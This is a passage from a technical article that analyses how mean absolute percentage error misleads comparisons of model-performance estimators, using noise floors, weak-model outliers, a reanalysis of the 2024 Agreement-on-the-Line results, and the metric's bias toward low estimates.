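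With enough questions to make zeros rare, the measured accuracy still varies, and this puts a floor under the MAPE that any estimator can expect. Suppose an estimator knows exactly how often a model succeeds in the long run and predicts that accuracy, a. On a test with n independent questions, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(a(1 − a)/n)

When both right and wrong answers are plentiful, the measured accuracy has roughly a normal distribution, and the average distance from the centre of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Dividing that distance by a gives the approximate floor:

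noise floor ≈ √(2(1 − a)/(πna))

| Long-run accuracy | Expected right answers out of 500 | Floor for MAPE | Floor for MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 50 | 10.7% | 1.1 points |
| 40% | 200 | 4.4% | 1.7 points |
| 80% | 400 | 1.8% | 1.4 points |

Every row uses a test of the same length, but the floor for MAPE is 14 times as high at 2% accuracy as at 80%. For weak models, the floor depends mainly on the expected number of right answers and is about 0.8 divided by the square root of that number. Lowering the floor to 5% takes about 64 questions at 80% accuracy and about 12,500 at 2%. The floor for MAE, by contrast, is lowest for the weakest model, because the measured accuracy of a model that almost always fails can't vary by many percentage points.

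Averaging over more models makes a study's MAPE more stable but doesn't lower its floor, because each APE is an absolute value, so the noise in the measured accuracies can't cancel. If half the models in a study have a true accuracy of 2% and half have 80%, and each takes a 500-question test, estimates that exactly match the true accuracies would still have a MAPE of about 13%.

The noise also hides real differences between estimators. At 2% accuracy with 500 questions, the same approximation gives a MAPE of about 30% for an estimator that is off by a fifth of the true accuracy, compared with 25% for a perfect one. A reader can't tell how much of a 30% MAPE comes from the estimator's error without knowing the test length and the accuracies.

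Baygin and colleagues give a formula for the range of long-run accuracies that fit a test result. For 380 right answers out of 400, their 95% interval is 92.4% to 96.7%, so the uncertainty is only a few per cent of the accuracy. For 10 out of 500, the interval is 1.1% to 3.6%, and its top is more than three times its bottom. For 0 out of 50, the interval extends up to 7.1%. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If many concern the same text or patient, the real uncertainty and the noise floor are both larger.

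The formula for the floor is itself too optimistic when right answers are few. It divides by the long-run accuracy, but a study has to divide by the measured one. When a weak model has an unlucky test, the measured accuracy is too low, so the error is large and the denominator small at the same time. Working through all the possible scores for 2% accuracy and 500 questions gives an average APE of about 30% for the perfect estimator, instead of 25%. (This leaves out a score of zero, which has a chance of about one in 24,000.)

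Leaving out zeros can give a very short test a lower MAPE than a longer, far more informative one. With 50 questions and 2% accuracy, the formula for the floor gives 79%, but the average APE after dropping zeros is only 23%, lower than on the 500-question test. This happens because dropping zeros removes the worst outcomes from the average, and the most common remaining score, one right answer out of 50, is exactly 2%.

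Dropping zeros also makes the models look more accurate than they are. The remaining tests have an average accuracy of 3.1%, although the model's long-run accuracy is 2%. For accuracies far below 1/n, nearly every test gives a zero, so estimators of such small probabilities need another kind of check.

### Models close to random guessing

A classifier that has learned nothing, or that fails completely on new data, is often about as accurate as random guessing. Its accuracy is then well above zero on a yes-or-no task, but only about 0.1% on a task with 1,000 equally common classes.

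Suppose an estimator overestimates accuracy by 9.9 points after such a collapse. On the yes-or-no task, it predicts 59.9% instead of 50%, and its APE is 19.8%. On the task with 1,000 classes, it predicts 10% instead of 0.1%, and its APE is 9,900%. The error in points is the same on both tasks, but the APE is 500 times as large on the second.

The noise also grows with the number of classes. For a model that guesses among k equally common classes, the formula for the noise floor becomes √(2(k − 1)/(πn)). With 500 test examples, it gives these values:

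| Classes | Expected right answers from guessing | Chance of scoring zero | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | almost none | 3.6% |
| 10 | 50 | almost none | 10.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.7% | about 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% | formula does not apply |

Lowering the floor to 5% would take about 250,000 labelled examples for a model that guesses among 1,000 classes, and about 255 for one that guesses on a yes-or-no task.

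Accuracy can fall below the level expected from guessing. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test set, which is zero if the class is absent. Tasks with free-form answers have no useful guessing level, so a weak model can easily score zero on them. On a four-option version of the same questions, it would usually score near 25%. Changing the answer format can therefore change an estimator's MAPE a great deal, even if its errors in percentage points stay about the same.

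The case for relative error is also weaker when a classifier's accuracy is close to that of random guessing. Doubling a tiny success rate is valuable when someone can rerun the model until it succeeds, but an image classifier with 1,000 classes is useless for labelling photographs whether its accuracy is 0.1% or 0.2%. Under MAPE, estimating 0.2% when the true accuracy is 0.1% is a 100% error, and so is estimating 80% when the true accuracy is 40%, but only the second mistake is likely to persuade someone to use a bad classifier.

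## How a few large errors dominate the average in a published comparison

MAPE gives every case the same weight, but some cases add far more to the result than others. Suppose a study has two groups of cases, with shares w₁ and w₂ of the total number and MAPEs of M₁ and M₂. The MAPE of the whole study is

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂

and the first group supplies w₁M₁/M of it. A group with 30% of the cases supplies more than half of the total as soon as its MAPE is more than 7/3 times that of the rest. Weak models can easily have percentage errors ten times as large as strong ones, so a minority of weak models can determine most of a published average.

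### Leaving out the shortest runs

Srivastava, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Towards High Performance, Portability, and Productivity* when predicting how long programs take to run. They were building a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions. Their compiler would choose between several versions of an operation and several processors, and to choose well it needed an estimate of how long each option would take. For each combination of operation, version and processor, they trained a neural network with fewer than 75 parameters on 250 random inputs and tested it on 250 others.

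Some very short runs had percentage errors of up to 5,000%. One such error among 250 test runs adds 20 percentage points to the MAPE, even if every other prediction is perfect. The researchers give a breakdown for one operation, matrix convolution on a graphics processor:

| Test runs | MAPE | Added to the overall MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest 30% | 128% | 38.4 points |
| Other 70% | 15% | 10.5 points |
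| All | 49% | 48.9 points |

Across all the experiments, the shortest 30% of runs accounted for about 80% of the MAPE. Those runs took 13% as long as the average test run, so they made up only about 4% of the total running time.

The training method probably contributed to this. Training minimized the networks' squared error in running time, which counts a one-millisecond miss the same on a short run as on a long one. MAPE measures relative error, so the same miss raises it more on a short run.

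Srivastava and colleagues left the shortest 30% of test runs out of the MAPEs they report, which lowers the MAPE for matrix convolution from 49% to 15%. The 3% MAPE in their abstract also leaves out the shortest 30%, although they don't mention this there.

The rule has some merit because the remaining average describes most runs reasonably well, and a few tiny denominators can no longer determine which method looks best. It also selects runs by their true running time, so every method is tested on the same runs. Dropping each method's largest errors instead would remove different runs for different methods, and would give the most help to the methods with the worst failures.

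But the reported MAPE no longer reflects how badly the networks predict short runs. A large percentage error on a short run often wastes little time, but the waste can add up because a program may repeat a short operation millions of times. The researchers also give the example of a compiler scheduling a small matrix multiplication and a very large one. The small one might finish sooner on the graphics processor, but it should go to the ordinary processor so that the graphics processor is free for the large one. A compiler that badly overestimates the small job's running time could send it to the graphics processor instead.

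The equivalent for performance estimators would be to leave out the weakest 30% of models. This is harder to defend, because a very short run uses few resources, while a model that fails on new data can do a lot of harm if nobody notices. Reporting the two groups separately, with 128% for the short runs and 15% for the rest, avoids the problem and gives readers much more information than the overall 49% or the 15% alone.

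Another option is to report the median error, which keeps every case but does not depend on how large the worst errors are. If the errors on the worst 30% of cases became ten times as large, the median would stay the same. This is useful when those errors come from tiny denominators, but a method can fail completely on 40% of cases and still have a very low median error.

### Six estimators on sixteen test sets

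The same issues affect a 2024 comparison, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task with a little more training. The paper tests whether the ALine methods, which estimate accuracy from how often models agree, work for these models. Models adapted from the same original may make nearly the same mistakes, so they may agree too often on new data and make the estimates too high.

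The researchers tried three ways to make the adapted models differ. They gave the final layer different random starting values, changed the order of the training data, or trained each model on a different random subset of the data. For image models tested on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs, ALine-D had a MAPE of 14.64% with different starting values, 37.01% with different orders and 35.85% with different subsets. They therefore varied the final layer's starting values in the main comparison. For the language tasks, they also mixed models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama.

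The main comparison covers six estimators: ALine-S, ALine-D, naive agreement, average thresholded confidence (ATC), average confidence and difference of confidences. It reports a MAPE for each of them on 16 test sets. Ten contain images, four contain questions about passages of text, and two contain pairs of sentences whose logical relationship the model has to identify. Four of the 16 rows show how much the results vary:

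| Test set | ALine-S | ALine-D | Naive agreement | ATC | Average confidence | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | 7.29% | 14.26% | 141.31% | 12.17% | 19.87% | 8.76% |
| OfficeHome-Product (product photographs) | 11.78% | 14.64% | 39.88% | 84.18% | 63.05% | 75.44% |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected photographs) | 8.43% | 8.44% | 22.21% | 3.02% | 15.53% | 8.43% |
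| SQuAD-Shifts Amazon (questions about reviews) | 4.93% | 3.61% | 26.46% | 24.35% | 34.93% | 7.31% |

Of the six methods, ATC has the lowest error on ImageNetV2 and the highest on OfficeHome-Product, so its overall rank depends on how a reader combines the rows. The paper gives no overall average, but readers can calculate one from its table.

### Does the ranking depend on a few rows?

Giving each of the 16 rows equal weight produces these figures:

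| Estimator | Mean of the rows | Median of the rows | Share of the total from its worst row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALine-S | 6.9% | 6.7% | 13% |
| ALine-D | 8.1% | 6.8% | 14% |
| Difference of confidences | 17.3% | 9.0% | 27% |
| ATC | 19.0% | 12.1% | 28% |
| Average confidence | 20.9% | 19.8% | 19% |
| Naive agreement | 31.4% | 25.9% | 28% |

If all rows had equal errors, each would contribute about 6% of the total. For naive agreement, the fMoW-WILDS row alone contributes 28%. Without that row, naive agreement's mean falls from 31.4% to 24.1%, but it is still the worst of the six.

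The six estimators rank in the same order by mean and median error, so the ALine methods' lead doesn't come from a few extreme rows. The size of the lead does depend on those rows, since difference of confidences has 2.5 times the error of ALine-S by the mean but only 1.3 times by the median.

Most of that change comes from OfficeHome, the set of pictures of household and office objects in four styles. Its four rows, out of 16, account for 61% of ATC's total and 64% of the total for difference of confidences. Without those rows, the mean is 10.0% for ATC, 8.2% for difference of confidences and 5.2% for ALine-S.

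Giving each row equal weight is itself debatable. OfficeHome and SQuAD-Shifts, the set of questions about passages, have four rows each, while many kinds of image corruption share one row for CIFAR-10-C. Averaging each of the two four-row sets into a single row leaves ten rows. The mean is then 12.6% for ATC and 6.2% for ALine-S. Naive agreement stays at 31.4%, but fMoW-WILDS now accounts for 45% of its total. The six methods keep the same order.

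In a typical row, the better ALine method is only slightly ahead of the best of the other four methods. An ALine method has the lowest MAPE in 13 of the 16 rows, but the median gap between these two is 1.4 percentage points of MAPE. The best alternative is difference of confidences in six rows, ATC in five, average confidence in three and naive agreement in two.

A user without labels can't tell which of the four will be best on a new dataset, so the largest errors matter too. In these 16 rows, the error never exceeds 14.2% for ALine-S or 17.8% for ALine-D, while each of the other four methods has at least one error above 60%. The median doesn't show this difference, even though avoiding very bad estimates may be the best reason to choose an ALine method.

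### The test sets left out

The main comparison leaves out 12 test sets with an R² of 0.95 or less, meaning that a straight line accounts for at most 95% of the variation in agreement rates on the new data. Ten of these were individual corruptions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The other two were Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, and iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras.

The results for the 12 excluded test sets, given in an appendix, are very different. ATC has the lowest MAPE on seven, naive agreement on three, and each ALine method on one. The mean MAPE over the 12 is 23.2% for ATC, 43.9% for ALine-S and 47.1% for ALine-D. The researchers acknowledge that ATC is significantly better where the agreement-based methods are unreliable.

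Putting all 28 rows together makes the choice of average decisive:

| Rows | ALine-S mean | ATC mean | ALine-S median | ATC median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 reported | 6.9% | 19.0% | 6.7% | 12.1% |
| 12 excluded | 43.9% | 23.2% | 46.1% | 22.0% |
| All 28 | 22.7% | 20.8% | 11.7% | 16.3% |

By the mean, ATC is now slightly ahead of ALine-S. By the median, ALine-S is clearly ahead.

However, the 28 rows are not comparable units. Each excluded corruption has a row to itself, while all the retained corruptions of the same photographs share one row. It is fairer to put the excluded corruptions back into their own collections. With 19 corruptions in each collection, all weighted equally, the results are:

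| Collection | ALine-S, without excluded | ATC, without excluded | ALine-S, all corruptions | ATC, all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 4.7% | 6.9% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 6.8% | 8.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 14.2% | 15.9% | 23.3% | 15.7% |

The same calculation for ALine-D on CIFAR-10-C gives 14.4%, close to the paper's 14.64% for all corruptions, so the weighting is roughly right.

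ALine-S is ahead of ATC on all three collections of corrupted photographs without the excluded corruptions, and behind on all three with them. But the collections are only three of 18 rows when iWildCam and Camelyon17 are added as rows of their own, and ALine-S still leads overall, with a mean of about 9% against 20% for ATC. ATC's narrow lead over the 28 rows therefore comes from giving single corruptions as much weight as whole datasets.

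The rule for excluding test sets is justified because a user can apply the same check without labels. The main comparison is therefore a fair test of how well ALine works when the data pass the check, but it doesn't cover users who still need an estimate when their data fail.

Such a user could use ALine-S when R² is above 0.95 and ATC otherwise, which would give a mean of 13.9% over the 28 rows, well below either method alone. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the choice of ATC as the fallback relies on already knowing from the appendix that it did well on the excluded test sets.

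How often the check fails depends on which models a study includes. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Teney and colleagues that some real datasets don't show a strong positive correlation between accuracy on old and new data when the models are more diverse. The excluded cases may therefore be more common in practice than in this comparison.

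The cutoff of 0.95 is also somewhat arbitrary. Baek and colleagues, who introduced the ALine methods, called an R² of at least 0.95 strong and one of at most 0.75 weak. They explained that they used these limits only to sort their eight main datasets, and that the accuracy and agreement lines match more closely as R² rises. Eleven of the 12 excluded test sets fall between the two limits, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.93.

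The remaining one, Camelyon17, has an R² of only 0.59, yet ALine-S's MAPE on it is 6.44%, lower than on nine of the 16 reported test sets. One likely reason is that Camelyon17 has only two classes, tumour and no tumour, so the denominators are rarely very small. A low MAPE on this dataset is therefore weaker evidence of a good estimate than the same MAPE on a task with many classes.

### The better of two calibrations

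One of the comparison's rules favours the confidence-based methods. These methods often work better after temperature scaling, which multiplies a model's raw scores by a single number so that its confidence better matches its accuracy on labelled validation data. The researchers computed each confidence-based estimate with and without temperature scaling and reported the lower error. Baek and colleagues did the same in 2022, following Garg and colleagues, who proposed ATC.

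A user can't pick the version with the lower error on each dataset, because that requires knowing the true accuracy on the new data. Suppose a method has errors of 12% and 20% on two datasets without temperature scaling, and 18% and 14% with it. Each version has a MAPE of 16%, but picking the better version on each dataset gives errors of 12% and 14%, which lowers the MAPE to 13%.

The ALine methods therefore lead in the main comparison despite this rule. The rule may also have contributed to ATC's success on the excluded test sets. The paper reports only the lower error, so readers can't calculate the size of the effect.

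The question-answering results may also compare errors on two different metrics. The confidence-based methods predict exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference answer. The ALine methods can also predict F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 is never lower than exact match for the same answers, so a miss of the same number of points is usually a smaller percentage of F1. For example, a 5-point miss is 7.7% of an exact-match score of 65% and 6.3% of an F1 score of 80%. If the ALine figures for these test sets refer to F1, the larger denominator makes the ALine methods look slightly better than they are.

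### The claimed margin of 20%

According to the paper's introduction, the margin over other methods is "as large as 20% mean absolute percentage error". According to a later passage, the next-best confidence-based method has up to 20% higher error on question answering. The table doesn't support the question-answering claim.

| SQuAD-Shifts test set | Better ALine method | Next-best confidence-based method | Difference |
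|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.48% | 9.18% (difference of confidences) | 5.70 points |
| Amazon | 3.61% | 7.31% (difference of confidences) | 3.70 points |
| New York Times | 1.64% | 2.80% (difference of confidences) | 1.16 points |
| New Wikipedia | 6.33% | 5.18% (ATC) | −1.15 points |

The largest difference is 5.7 percentage points (9.18% against 3.48%), and on the new Wikipedia passages ATC does better than both ALine methods. The figure of 20% probably comes from the Amazon passages, where ATC has a MAPE of 24.35%, about 20 points above the ALine methods, but ATC is not the next-best method there. "20% higher" is also wrong as a relative difference, because 9.18% is about 164% higher than 3.48%.

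For all tasks together, the claimed margin is too small. On OfficeHome-Product, ALine-S is 28 points ahead of naive agreement, the best of the other methods, and 72 points ahead of ATC. On fMoW-WILDS, it is 134 points ahead of naive agreement. A single "largest margin" is not very informative because it can be anything from 6 to 134 points, depending on the task and the rival method.

### One entry of 3078

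The entry "3078" for ALine-S on OfficeHome is probably 30.78 with a missing decimal point. It comes from the experiment on ways of making models differ. The conference version of the paper has the same entry, but this is weak evidence that the number is right, because both versions may use the same table.

A real MAPE of 3078% would require a model with a true accuracy of 3.1% or less, assuming no estimate is above 100%. ALine-S meets this condition when it fits the line on the probit scale and converts the result back to an accuracy, as Baek and colleagues describe. The 2024 appendix leaves the transform out of its final formula, which taken literally could produce an estimate above 100%, so the limit would no longer hold. But the main text describes using the probit scale, so the omission is probably only in the notation.

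The possible misprint has a huge effect on the average for models trained on different subsets of the data:

| Source of difference between models | Mean MAPE over the four training styles |
|---|---|
| Random final layers | 12.5% |
| Different data orders | 48.2% |
| Different data subsets, with 30.78% | 80.8% |
| Different data subsets, with 3078% | 842.6% |

Random final layers have the lowest MAPE either way, so the paper's main conclusion from this experiment doesn't depend on the entry. But anyone who included the table's values in a larger average would get a badly wrong result.

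An MAE of 3,078 points is impossible when estimates are between 0% and 100%, so the same slip would be easy to notice in an MAE table, though a smaller one might not be. The 2022 paper by Baek and colleagues reports MAE, and its error for average confidence is 66.2 points on ImageNetV2 but at most 13.3 on each of the other nine datasets. The ImageNetV2 entry accounts for 58% of the method's total error and raises its mean to 11.4 points, while its median is 4.5. The entry may be a slip for 6.62, because it is the only one of 60 with a single decimal place. One large error can therefore dominate an average in points too, but the maximum of 100 points limits its effect.

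### From percentages back to points

The 2024 comparison doesn't list the true accuracies beside its MAPEs, so a reader can't convert the results to percentage points. Naive agreement's MAPE of 141.31% on fMoW-WILDS would be an average error of 28 points if every model had a true accuracy of 20%, and 57 points if every model had 40%. If the accuracies differ, the calculation requires each model's accuracy and error.

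The MAPE in per cent is an upper limit on the MAE in points, because dividing an error by an accuracy of at most 1 can't make it smaller. ALine-S's average error is therefore at most 7.29 points on fMoW-WILDS and at most 14.17 points on any of the 16 reported test sets. For naive agreement on fMoW-WILDS, the limit is useless because it is above 100 points.

The missing accuracies also make it hard to compare rows. ATC's MAPE is 72.4 percentage points higher than ALine-S's on OfficeHome-Product and 5.4 points lower on ImageNetV2, so its loss looks 13 times as large as its win. If all the models had a true accuracy of 10% on OfficeHome-Product and 70% on ImageNetV2, the loss would be 7.2 points of accuracy and the win 3.8 points, so the loss would be less than twice as large as the win. The real accuracies may be quite different, but the table doesn't rule these values out.

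Weak models may dominate the average within each row too. The researchers stopped training at different times to get an even spread of accuracies on the original data. This helps when fitting a line, but it means that a row can include barely trained models that nobody would use, and these have the smallest denominators. Baek and colleagues found that ATC estimates are poor for models with low accuracy on new data, while ALine does about equally well on weak and strong models. MAPE would magnify exactly this difference, as in an invented row with five models:

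| True accuracy | Miss of an even estimator | Its APE | Miss of an estimator that is poor on weak models | Its APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 40% | 12 points | 120% |
| 30% | 4 points | 13.3% | 4 points | 13.3% |
| 50% | 4 points | 8% | 2 points | 4% |
| 70% | 4 points | 5.7% | 1 point | 1.4% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.4% | 1 point | 1.1% |
| **Average** | **4 points** | **14.3%** | **4 points** | **28.0%** |

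The two estimators have the same MAE, but the second has almost twice the MAPE. Its error on the weakest model accounts for 86% of that MAPE. A user who deploys only models with at least 50% accuracy should prefer the second estimator, despite its higher MAPE.

The 2022 paper reports separate results for three of the datasets in the main 2024 comparison, which allows a partial check on whether something similar explains ALine's lead over ATC. The models are different, so the figures can't be converted into each other, but the rankings can be compared.

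| Dataset | ALine-S, MAE in 2022 | ATC, MAE in 2022 | ALine-S, MAPE in 2024 | ATC, MAPE in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 points | 1.21 points | 1.99% | 2.60% |
| fMoW-WILDS | 1.44 points | 1.53 points | 7.29% | 12.17% |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.08 points | 1.14 points | 8.43% | 3.02% |

ALine-S has a lower error than ATC on the first two datasets and a higher error on the third, whichever measure is used. On fMoW-WILDS, however, ATC's error is 6% larger than ALine-S's in the 2022 figures but 67% larger in the 2024 figures. The wider gap may come partly from the new models and partly from the percentage error, but separating the two effects would require the true and estimated accuracy of each model.

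## Why the metric rewards estimates that are too low

An estimator has to turn incomplete information into a single number, and the error measure determines which number is best. Suppose a hospital's unlabelled scans fit true accuracies of 30% and 60% equally well. Every estimate from 30% to 60% then has the same expected absolute error, but the expected percentage error is lowest for an estimate of 30%, at 25%, and highest for an estimate of 60%, at 50%.

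### The best report under uncertainty

If a model's true accuracy is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%, the expected APE of an estimate is the average of its APEs in the three cases.

| Report | APE if the truth is 10% | APE if the truth is 50% | APE if the truth is 90% | Expected APE | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 80% | 89% | 56% | 40 points |
| 50% | 400% | 0% | 44% | 148% | 26.7 points |
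| 90% | 800% | 80% | 0% | 293% | 40 points |

Predicting the middle value minimizes absolute error, but predicting 10% minimizes percentage error, even though 10% is too low two times out of three.

When the true accuracy is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%, raising the estimate from 10% to 11% increases the expected absolute percentage error (APE). The change lowers the APE by 2 percentage points if the true accuracy is 50% and by 1.1 points if it is 90%, but raises it by 10 points if it is 10%.

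The general rule follows from rewriting the expected error. If the possible true values are y₁, y₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected APE of a report m is

p₁|m − y₁|/y₁ + p₂|m − y₂|/y₂ + … = (p₁/y₁)|m − y₁| + (p₂/y₂)|m − y₂| + …

The right-hand side is an expected absolute error with p/y in place of each probability. The median minimises expected absolute error because half the weight lies on either side of it, so moving in either direction doesn't reduce the error. The best value to report under MAPE is therefore the weighted median of the possible true values, where each value's weight is its probability divided by the value itself. In the example, the weights are proportional to 10, 2 and 1.1. The lowest value has 76% of the total weight, so it is the weighted median.

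*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves that, for a continuous outcome with density f(y), the forecast that minimises expected absolute percentage error is the median of a distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. De Myttenaere and colleagues used the same 1/y weighting to fit models. Minimising MAPE on a training set is equivalent to minimising MAE with a weight of 1/y on each example, so any median-regression software that accepts weights can do it.

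Squaring the percentage errors still rewards reports that are too low. The best report is then the mean of 1/y divided by the mean of 1/y², a 1998 result by Park and Stefanski that Gneiting cites. In the example, that is 12.5%, while ordinary squared error is lowest at the mean, 50%. The low report therefore comes from dividing by the true accuracy, whether or not the errors are squared.

If the true accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between L and H, MAPE favours reporting the weighted median, √(LH), over the ordinary median, which is halfway between L and H. For a range from 10% to 90%, it favours a report of 30% instead of 50%. For 2% to 10%, it favours 4.5% instead of 6%. For 80% to 90%, the two medians are practically the same, at 84.9% and 85%.

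### Uncertainty by a factor

For weak models, it is often natural to express uncertainty as a factor, such as "4%, give or take a factor of 1.6". A log-normal distribution describes this kind of uncertainty. The logarithm of the true value has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the median of the value itself is exp(μ). (The distribution has no upper limit, so it suits accuracies only when values near 100% are very unlikely.)

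Dividing the density by y multiplies the density of x = ln y by e^(−x). For a normal distribution, this moves the centre down by σ² and leaves the spread unchanged. The best report under MAPE is therefore

exp(μ − σ²)

West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, notes that for a lognormal distribution, the report with the lowest expected percentage error is the mode, the value at which the density is highest. If the true accuracy has a median of 4% and its logarithm has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, that report is 3.1%, or 22% below the median. The true accuracy is above it 69% of the time.

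The gain from reporting the lower value depends on σ:

| σ | Factor that covers about two-thirds of cases | Best report, compared with the median | Chance that the truth is above it | Expected MAPE of the best report | Expected MAPE of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1% lower | 54% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 6% lower | 60% | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 22% lower | 69% | 38.3% | 43.4% |
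| 1 | 2.72 | 63% lower | 84% | 68.3% | 112.6% |

At σ = 1, reporting the median gives a worse MAPE than always reporting zero. The lower report gives a better MAPE than zero does, but it is too low in five cases out of six.

### Simulations in forecasting and software engineering

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The "statistician" knows how the data are generated and reports the true expected value for each day, which averages 1. The "optimist" always reports 5, and the "pessimist" always reports 0.05.

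| Forecaster | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error, as a multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 0.96 | 14,000 |

The pessimist has by far the lowest percentage error, despite using no information about the day. Gneiting then added a forecaster who knows what the statistician knows and tailors each forecast to the error measure. For percentage error, this forecaster predicts 0.0000000001 every day and has a mean error of 1.00, or 100%.

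The percentage errors are so extreme because the asset's value is often very close to zero, which makes the expected percentage error infinite for every positive forecast. The table slightly overstates the case against percentage error, since the pessimist also narrowly wins on absolute error. That happens because the statistician reports the mean, while absolute error is lowest at the median, which is less than half the mean here. A forecaster who reports the median has an absolute error of 0.86, well below the pessimist's. Knowing the process therefore helps under absolute error if the forecaster reports the median, whereas the best forecast under percentage error does not depend on that knowledge.

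The problem also arises in software engineering, where engineers predict how much work a project will take, usually in person-months, and call MAPE the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE). *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models* (Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd, 2005) describes MMRE as the field's default measure and cites a common standard that counts values up to 25% as acceptable.

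*A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE* (Foss, Stensrud and colleagues, 2003) tested whether MMRE picks the better of two competing models. With real projects nobody knows the correct model, but in a simulation the researchers choose it and can check whether MMRE selects it. They found that MMRE does not always select the best model and recommended against using it to compare models. According to Myrtveit and colleagues, the models were linear, and several other common measures also failed to choose consistently.

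The working paper from the year before, *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002), made much stronger claims. Its abstract states that MMRE "does not select the best model" and calls the conclusions of the past 15 to 25 years unreliable. The published abstract says only that the findings cast some doubt on studies that rely on MMRE. The milder claim is easier to defend because a measure that sometimes picks the wrong model may still have picked the right one in many past studies.

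Suppose actual project effort varies log-normally around a correct model's predictions, with σ = 0.5, and a rival model predicts 22% less for every project. Over many projects, the correct model's MMRE is about 43% and the rival's is about 38%. If a manager adopts the rival because its MMRE is lower, about 69% of projects will need more work than planned, instead of half.

This bias is only part of the reason why some studies in the field found that regression beats machine learning and others found the opposite. Myrtveit and colleagues simulated such comparisons and concluded that the usual procedure is unreliable. It takes a single data set, predicts each project from all the others, and reports one summary measure. Replacing MMRE would not make a comparison based on a few dozen projects reliable.

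Tofallis also used simulated data, in which each actual value is the model's value multiplied by a random factor. He found MAPE far worse at selecting the right model than a measure based on the logarithm of prediction over truth. The errors in these data are proportional to the size of the quantity, so the bias persists even where a relative measure makes sense.

Despite these warnings, MAPE was still the most common measure of numerical error for models that help choose software settings by predicting how each will perform, according to *Accuracy Can Lie* (2025).

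### Scoring estimators and tuning them

Scoring finished estimators by MAPE doesn't change their estimates, so the bias can affect only the ranking, and only if some estimators tend to be lower than others. None of the six methods in the 2024 comparison sets its estimates by minimising MAPE, so the metric didn't cause any of them to estimate low, though it may have improved the ranking of any that did.

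Tuning is more harmful, because the bias then becomes part of the estimator. Suppose a developer has three labelled test sets and wants to multiply all of an estimator's outputs by a constant. The estimator gives twice the true value on one test set, exactly the true value on another, and half the true value on the third, so there is no obvious reason to change it.

| True accuracy | Current estimate | APE | Halved estimate | APE |
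|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 75% |
| **MAPE** | | **50%** | | **42%** |
| **MAE** | | **20 points** | | **28.3 points** |

The constant with the lowest MAPE is 0.5, so the developer would halve every estimate. Minimising MAE would leave the estimates unchanged. Users would see the halved estimates, so the harm would continue after the comparison. MAPE would not reveal the problem, because halving the estimates lowers it, but the average signed error (estimate minus truth) would, because it falls from −6.7 points to −28.3.

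Selecting one estimator from many by MAPE has a similar effect. The developer doesn't change any of the candidates, but those that tend to estimate too low are more likely to be chosen. With many candidates, such as hundreds of versions of one method with different settings, selection is almost the same as tuning.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) criticises papers that score all methods by absolute error but train only their own method to minimise it, while the rivals minimise squared error. The same objection applies if a new performance estimator is tuned for MAPE and the established ones aren't. Part of the new estimator's lead then comes from that tuning, and may reflect only lower estimates.

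Gneiting advises organisers either to announce the error measure before anyone makes a forecast, or to ask for a particular summary, such as the median, and use a measure under which that summary is the best report. Announcing MAPE in advance is fair to all competitors, but it encourages them to submit estimates that are too low. Asking for the median and then scoring by MAPE penalises competitors who report it.

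### When the effect is small

Defenders of MAPE can reply that the bias hardly matters if estimates are precise and the true values are far from zero. An experiment by de Myttenaere and colleagues supports this. They generated 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points around a wavy curve with heights between about −0.2 and 1, and fitted one model to minimise MAE and another to minimise MAPE. They repeated the experiment after adding a constant to all the values, which moves them away from zero without changing their spread.

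| Constant added | Test MAPE of the model fitted for MAE | Test MAPE of the model fitted for MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128.62% | 94.09% |
| 1 | 51.39% | 39.53% |
| 2.5 | 10.58% | 10.98% |
| 10 | 2.39% | 2.40% |
| 100 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Without the constant, the model fitted for MAPE predicts values at or near zero wherever the data can be either positive or negative, which keeps its error there to about 100%. With a constant of 2.5 or more, the two models perform almost equally well, though the one fitted for MAPE is slightly worse on the test data.

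Estimating the performance of strong models is similar to the cases in the lower rows. If a classifier's true accuracy is equally likely to be 85%, 90% or 95%, the weights are nearly equal and the best report is 90% under either measure. The effect is also small for the best methods in the 2024 comparison. If ALine-S's errors were log-normal and centred on the truth, reporting lower values would improve its mean MAPE of about 7% by only about 0.03 percentage points, far too little to explain its lead over the confidence-based methods.

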